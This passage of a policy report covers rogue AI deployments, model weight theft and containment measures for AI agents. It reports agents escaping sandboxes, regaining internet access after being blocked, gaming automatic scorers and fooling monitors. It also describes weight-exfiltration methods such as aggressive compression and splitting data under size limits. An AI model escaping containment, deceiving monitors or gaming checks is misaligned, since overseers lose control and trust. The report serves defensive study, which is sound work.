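A rogue deployment can run inside the developer's own data centre or elsewhere. According to Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, the internal kind is easier to shut down because the company knows where the data centre is.

METR studied the risk of rogue deployments in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

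METR based this partly on the agents' weaknesses. They could finish software projects that would take an expert weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. They also had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitors could read their plans. The METR researcher who played a hostile AI attacking Anthropic's monitoring system disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately.

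The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems had kept running despite attempts to shut them down only in certain laboratory settings, and were still far from being able to do so reliably. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Both assessments predate the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra, one of its investigators, was much more alarmed by late August, though she stressed that this was her personal view. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks leading agents will probably be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. They could then draw newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring, which would make them harder to remove as the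 company handed more work to AI.

Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the rogue deployment. The takeover is more speculative because the company would have to keep missing the problem while it trained several new models. The forecast has better support because the methods the agents developed to fool an automatic scorer could also mislead a person reading the same records.

Cotra's view also conflicts less with METR's than it first appears to. METR's reassurance depends on the company making shutdown a high priority. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue, although they could have stopped them at any time. A rogue deployment that couldn't resist a shutdown could therefore still last a long time if nobody realised one was necessary.

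In a more recent but less specific assessment, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October that AI agents had already broken out of sandboxes and into other systems. Sourbut considered full escape and infiltration of a company from within still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". As of early December, no lasting rogue deployment is publicly known, although the public would not know about a well-hidden one.

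### When regaining control is possible but very costly

Gruetzemacher distinguishes between extremely costly and impossible recovery. If recovery is possible, governments need a plan for it, but if it would be impossible, they have to change the conditions before an escape, for example by giving people a physical power cut-off for data centres that no software can override.

In Gruetzemacher's framework, the response to an incident has two stages. Containment stops the AI from operating freely, and neutralisation removes the threat before anyone lifts the emergency measures. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows on a small scale why both are necessary. Staff blocked the agents' route to the internet and restarted the hacking tests three days later, but by the next day agents were online again.

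Gruetzemacher also distinguishes AI systems that deliberately resist control from accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise. An automatic circuit breaker may end an accident by cutting the connections, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. An AI that resists will adapt, so the response has to escalate. The table summarises the measures for each level of severity.

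| Severity | If the AI resists | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Network shutdowns, cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and industry | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

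Class 2 measures against a hostile AI could themselves be catastrophic, because people depend on electricity for food, medicine and life support. Barnett describes more extreme options from a RAND report, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses that would disable electronics on the ground. The pulses might still fail, since some data centres have shielding. Developers choosing a containment level should treat an escape as irreversible if governments could reverse it only through such measures.

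DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the "AI Kill Switch Act" in Congress in July. A government kill switch could be a useful backup if a company hesitated to shut down its own model, but it wouldn't help with a copy whose location nobody knew.

### Testing whether an escaped model can be stopped

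A developer could test its response to an internal rogue deployment with an unannounced drill. A small team would start a harmless deployment without authorisation, record how long other staff took to notice it and stop every copy, and check a month later whether any copy had restarted. The time between the first warning and the shutdown would be especially informative, because OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before they stopped the tests.

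Recovery from an external escape is harder to test. If cloud providers agreed, researchers could let a harmless program with a realistic budget move between rented computers while another team tried to remove it. If the team could not remove a simple program, it would have little chance of removing a capable model. Removing the program would be weaker evidence that a real escape could be reversed, because real copies could also hide on stolen machines.

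Governments could also estimate how many clusters of chips they haven't located are large enough to run a leading model. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips may leave no formal records. An escaped model would have fewer places to run if governments knew about and monitored nearly all suitable clusters.

A single copy that survived a determined search for weeks would show that some escapes can't be reversed in practice. Successful shutdowns can't prove that later models' escapes could be reversed, because those models may be better at hiding. Developers would therefore need to repeat the drills with each new model.

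## What the evidence implies for protecting weights and containing agents

Developers have to prevent the theft of weights because stolen weights may never be recovered, whereas a fast shutdown can still limit the harm from an agent that leaves its sandbox. Protecting weights mainly requires giving fewer people access and narrowing the routes out, while containing agents requires tested barriers and staff who are willing to stop a run.

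### Fewer people near the weights

In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

Suppose each person with access has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of helping a thief, willingly or by mistake. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one helps is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). With 20 people, it is about 2%. If copying the weights also requires a second person's approval, a thief needs help from at least two of the 20, and the chance falls to about 0.02%.

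The last figure is too optimistic, because a spy agency that recruits one employee may recruit another. An approver who accepts every request without reading it adds very little protection, like the night checks at Clinton. Two-person approval works best when the second person has time to ask questions and no stake in the project.

Besides requiring a second employee's approval, Anthropic allows only devices it manages to log in to systems that hold weights, and it rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks even if the password is correct. These rules make a stolen password much less useful. Their main drawback is that they slow down researchers who need the weights.

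An insider-threat programme covers the people who still have access. It usually combines background checks, records of who opened what, and a way for staff to report concerns about a colleague. Google was slow to detect Ding's uploads, and officials at Clinton did not act on the allegations about Mitchell, so a programme needs someone whose job is to follow up on warning signs. The same person could review unusual requests from AI agents. Heavy monitoring may make staff less willing to admit mistakes, so it makes sense to concentrate surveillance on the few systems that hold weights.

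Confidential computing protects weights from people who control the computers. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a sealed part of the processor, so a cloud provider's employee should not be able to read them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists it among the basic protections for AI systems. It would help with Habryka's worry about data centre staff, but the SL5 Task Force considers current chips inadequate against the strongest attackers. It also can't protect the weights from someone who has permission to run software inside the sealed part. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would have to work inside it too, which could slow them down.

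### Limits on outgoing data

The stricter the limit on outgoing data, the longer it takes to steal a model's weights. Copying out 2 terabytes of weights takes about 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second and about 83 days at 1 gigabyte an hour.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, as one of more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. The limits let the company block traffic that looked like an attempt to steal weights. Setting them also required the company to work out what data was leaving its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect.

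A thief can weaken the limit by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, whereas a thief can compress it much further and repair it later with extra training. They compressed a small model to a sixteenth of its size, and after repair it lost only 1.6% on a general knowledge test. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. They estimate that a thief could compress a model 16 to 100 times with little loss.

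| Size of the stolen file | At 1 gigabyte a second | At 1 gigabyte an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes, uncompressed | 33 minutes | 83 days |
| 125 gigabytes, compressed 16 times | 2 minutes | 5 days |
| 20 gigabytes, compressed 100 times | 20 seconds | 20 hours |

A faster theft is also less likely to be detected. If the developer has a 2% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief has a 19% chance of going unnoticed for 83 days (0.98⁸³) but a 90% chance over five days. To make a thief with 16-fold compression take 83 days, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 63 megabytes an hour. The main experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress even better, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, without testing a repaired model.

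Thieves also split stolen data into pieces small enough to stay under a size limit. *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of hacking methods, lists many tools that do this. An alarm that looks only for large transfers would miss these pieces. A cap on total outgoing data works better, provided it covers every account and connection over a long period. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

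Capping the data that can leave the computers holding a model's weights also limits how many customers those computers can serve. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A cap of 1 gigabyte an hour would then serve about 800,000 users, which is far too few for a popular chatbot, and it would be too low for a service that sends video.

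Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests a way around this. The developer keeps its stronger model in an inner data centre and puts copies of a weaker model, which it could accept losing, in both the inner data centre and an outer one. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, so the inner data centre only has to send corrections. Researchers who use the stronger model heavily could work on computers inside the zone covered by the upload limit, so that most of their data never has to leave it.

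The Redwood post gives this scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. These are guesses by someone who admits to not being a security expert. *Haiku to Opus* extends the idea by giving more capable models stricter limits. The most capable would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply.

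Developers can also check for data hidden in a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes ways to estimate whether the claimed model produced each piece of text, which limits how much data a thief could hide in the answers. They don't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. Brown and colleagues recommend adding a hidden mark to the weights, which is cheap and could help identify a stolen copy. The mark may deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

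Even a perfect limit on moving the weights out of the data centre would not stop a hacker or a rogue agent from running the model inside it. Preventing that requires control over who and what can use the computers.

### Closing the network and testing it

OpenAI's agents had escaped through a shared service, so in August the company planned to close indirect routes to the internet too. Under the plan, research computers could reach only approved destinations, and high-risk work would have no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. For hacking tests, it asks outside partners to allow only one connection, to the model itself, and to keep the access keys outside the sandbox.

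An agent without internet access can't look things up or install new tools, so a test may understate what it could do. Giving it stored copies of online material recovers some of what is lost, but those copies still contain text written by third parties. In a draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) treats any third-party input as potentially malicious and notes that nobody knows how to secure agents completely.

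A developer could give each run its own password, valid only until the run ends, instead of a shared one like the password OpenAI withdrew. Staff could then cut off one agent without stopping the rest, and could tell from the logs which agent did what. This suggestion is an inference from the incident. The change would take some engineering work but would hardly limit what an agent can do. But passwords can't protect a service that doesn't always require one. Two days after OpenAI's repairs, agents rebuilt their message board through a function that needed no login.

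Anthropic and OpenAI both now want several independent layers of defence. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI requires risky code to run in a VM, with one network barrier around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. Neither the agent nor a service it has taken over should be able to change these barriers.

If each of two barriers has a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But if there is also a 0.5% chance that a single fault defeats both, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 200. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports that developers test safeguards both separately and together. Testing them together is more likely to reveal a shared fault.

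Under Anthropic's rules for hacking tests, evaluators must check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed. They should also ask the model to look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is developing similar tests that run continuously, because several small changes over days or weeks can open an unintended gap. These tests use staff time and computing power, but one long test can cover thousands of runs if nothing changes between them.

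Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, since agents given impossible tasks often look for other ways to finish. Evaluators should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no connection. If the connection is open by mistake, the model still has a clear rule and less reason to think that real websites are part of a simulation.

### Who can stop a run?

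Under its August plan, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

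A response within an hour would probably have been fast enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. But at the pace Hugging Face recorded, agents could still take about 300 actions in that time. Anthropic's new monitor is faster. If it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Automatic stops interrupt some harmless tests. If a developer runs 100,000 tests a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will stop 100 harmless tests a day. Restarting them may take little effort, but people who investigate 100 false alarms a day may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training exercises, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing them. It therefore makes sense to let the monitor stop a test immediately and require a person's approval only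 to restart it.

### What the companies have done and what it cost

By 31 August Anthropic had moved its high-risk hacking tests into stronger isolation and restarted them. It had also resumed most of its training, but some risky exercises were still on hold. In a later assessment, Anthropic confirmed that partners must meet its requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

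OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company quarantined the weights of the research model behind the attack and delayed some training. Several other remedies were still in development, including a company-wide tool for stopping tests and clearer rules on who makes decisions in an incident. Outside testers have found gaps in both companies' monitoring.

These measures take a lot of computing power, time and staff. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features.

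Some of the delay also improved the research. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that were broken or that a model could pass by cheating. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Repairing the exercises may therefore make agents less likely to try to get past their barriers.

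### A ladder with a floor

A developer could adopt all these measures without using levels, but levels help it decide where to spend more. The evidence from escapes suggests changing how the levels work, and the table shows one possible design. Its parts come from prisons, security engineers and AI companies, but the combination is an inference from the evidence and nobody has tested it.

| Part | Which agents | Measures |
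|---|---|---|
| Floor | All | Network closed by default, a separate password for each run, logs the agent can't alter, automatic stop |
| Stronger barrier | Those using a model skilled at hacking | Second independent barrier, escape test before each run, live monitoring |
| Narrower access | Those that can reach weights, private data or working systems | Two-person approval for risky actions, limits on outgoing data, complete review of logs |

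Every agent must have a minimum level of containment, or floor, whatever its score. Engineers at Trail of Bits and elsewhere proposed strict protection for every capable agent, and OpenAI's August plan combines a higher baseline for all research with extra safeguards for risky work. Prison records support a floor because the fence seems to prevent far more escapes than the finer distinctions in security behind it. OpenAI's message board also began with agents that were missing files for ordinary tasks, which a tiered system might have rated as low-risk. A floor makes small experiments slower to set up, although a developer can shorten the delay by building the required protections into the standard sandbox.

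The weights need a floor too. It should protect against employees and agents that already have access, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard largely leaves out.

Above the floor, a developer would score both the model and its access. An agent with a highly capable model and sensitive access would get the extra measures for each. The Frontier Model Forum says developers consider a model's abilities, its setting and likely attackers, and that better-behaved models might need fewer access restrictions. Loosening restrictions for good behavior is risky while models behave differently when they suspect a test. A developer could give better-behaved models wider permissions but keep the outer barrier, even though it is a burden for trivial work.

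### Overrides and changes

Developers will need exceptions, and a written record lets them learn which ones were mistakes. OpenAI plans to approve live internet access for research case by case. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The prison evidence suggests also requiring a written reason, an approver from outside the project and an expiry date for each override. If a developer starts 200 projects a month and one in 20 needs an exception, hour-long reviews would take only ten hours a month, though a project might wait a day or two for its answer.

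A containment level should also change when the system does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and better monitoring, then restored limited access. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and extended monitoring to all its uses with tools. Anthropic requires each repaired training exercise to pass a new review before reuse.

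A full review after every change would halt research, because engineers may change an agent's software many times a day. Automated tests could check most changes. A person would need to review only those that retrain the model, give it a new tool or open a new connection, including one to other agents.

### Checking practice instead of paperwork

Anthropic's filters for biological weapons requests are a good example of why written rules aren't enough. From May 2025 to April 2026, the outside contractors who rate the model's answers could use the model without those filters. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, about 133 million exchanges, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But its February risk report had not considered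 the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, according to The Next Web.

An auditor who read the policy would have concluded that the filters were on. Sending a harmless test request through each route every week would have exposed the fault within days instead of after eleven months. The same method works for containment. Testers can try to reach the internet from a sandbox, ask for weights without a valid reason, or trigger an alarm at night and time the response. OpenAI plans to use automated tests and decoys to check its controls regularly. Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents.

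These tests take staff away from other work and interrupt research. They also create a risk, because an outside tester with deep access could become an insider threat. A developer can limit that risk by giving testers dummy files instead of real weights. The test would still show whether anyone could get a file out.
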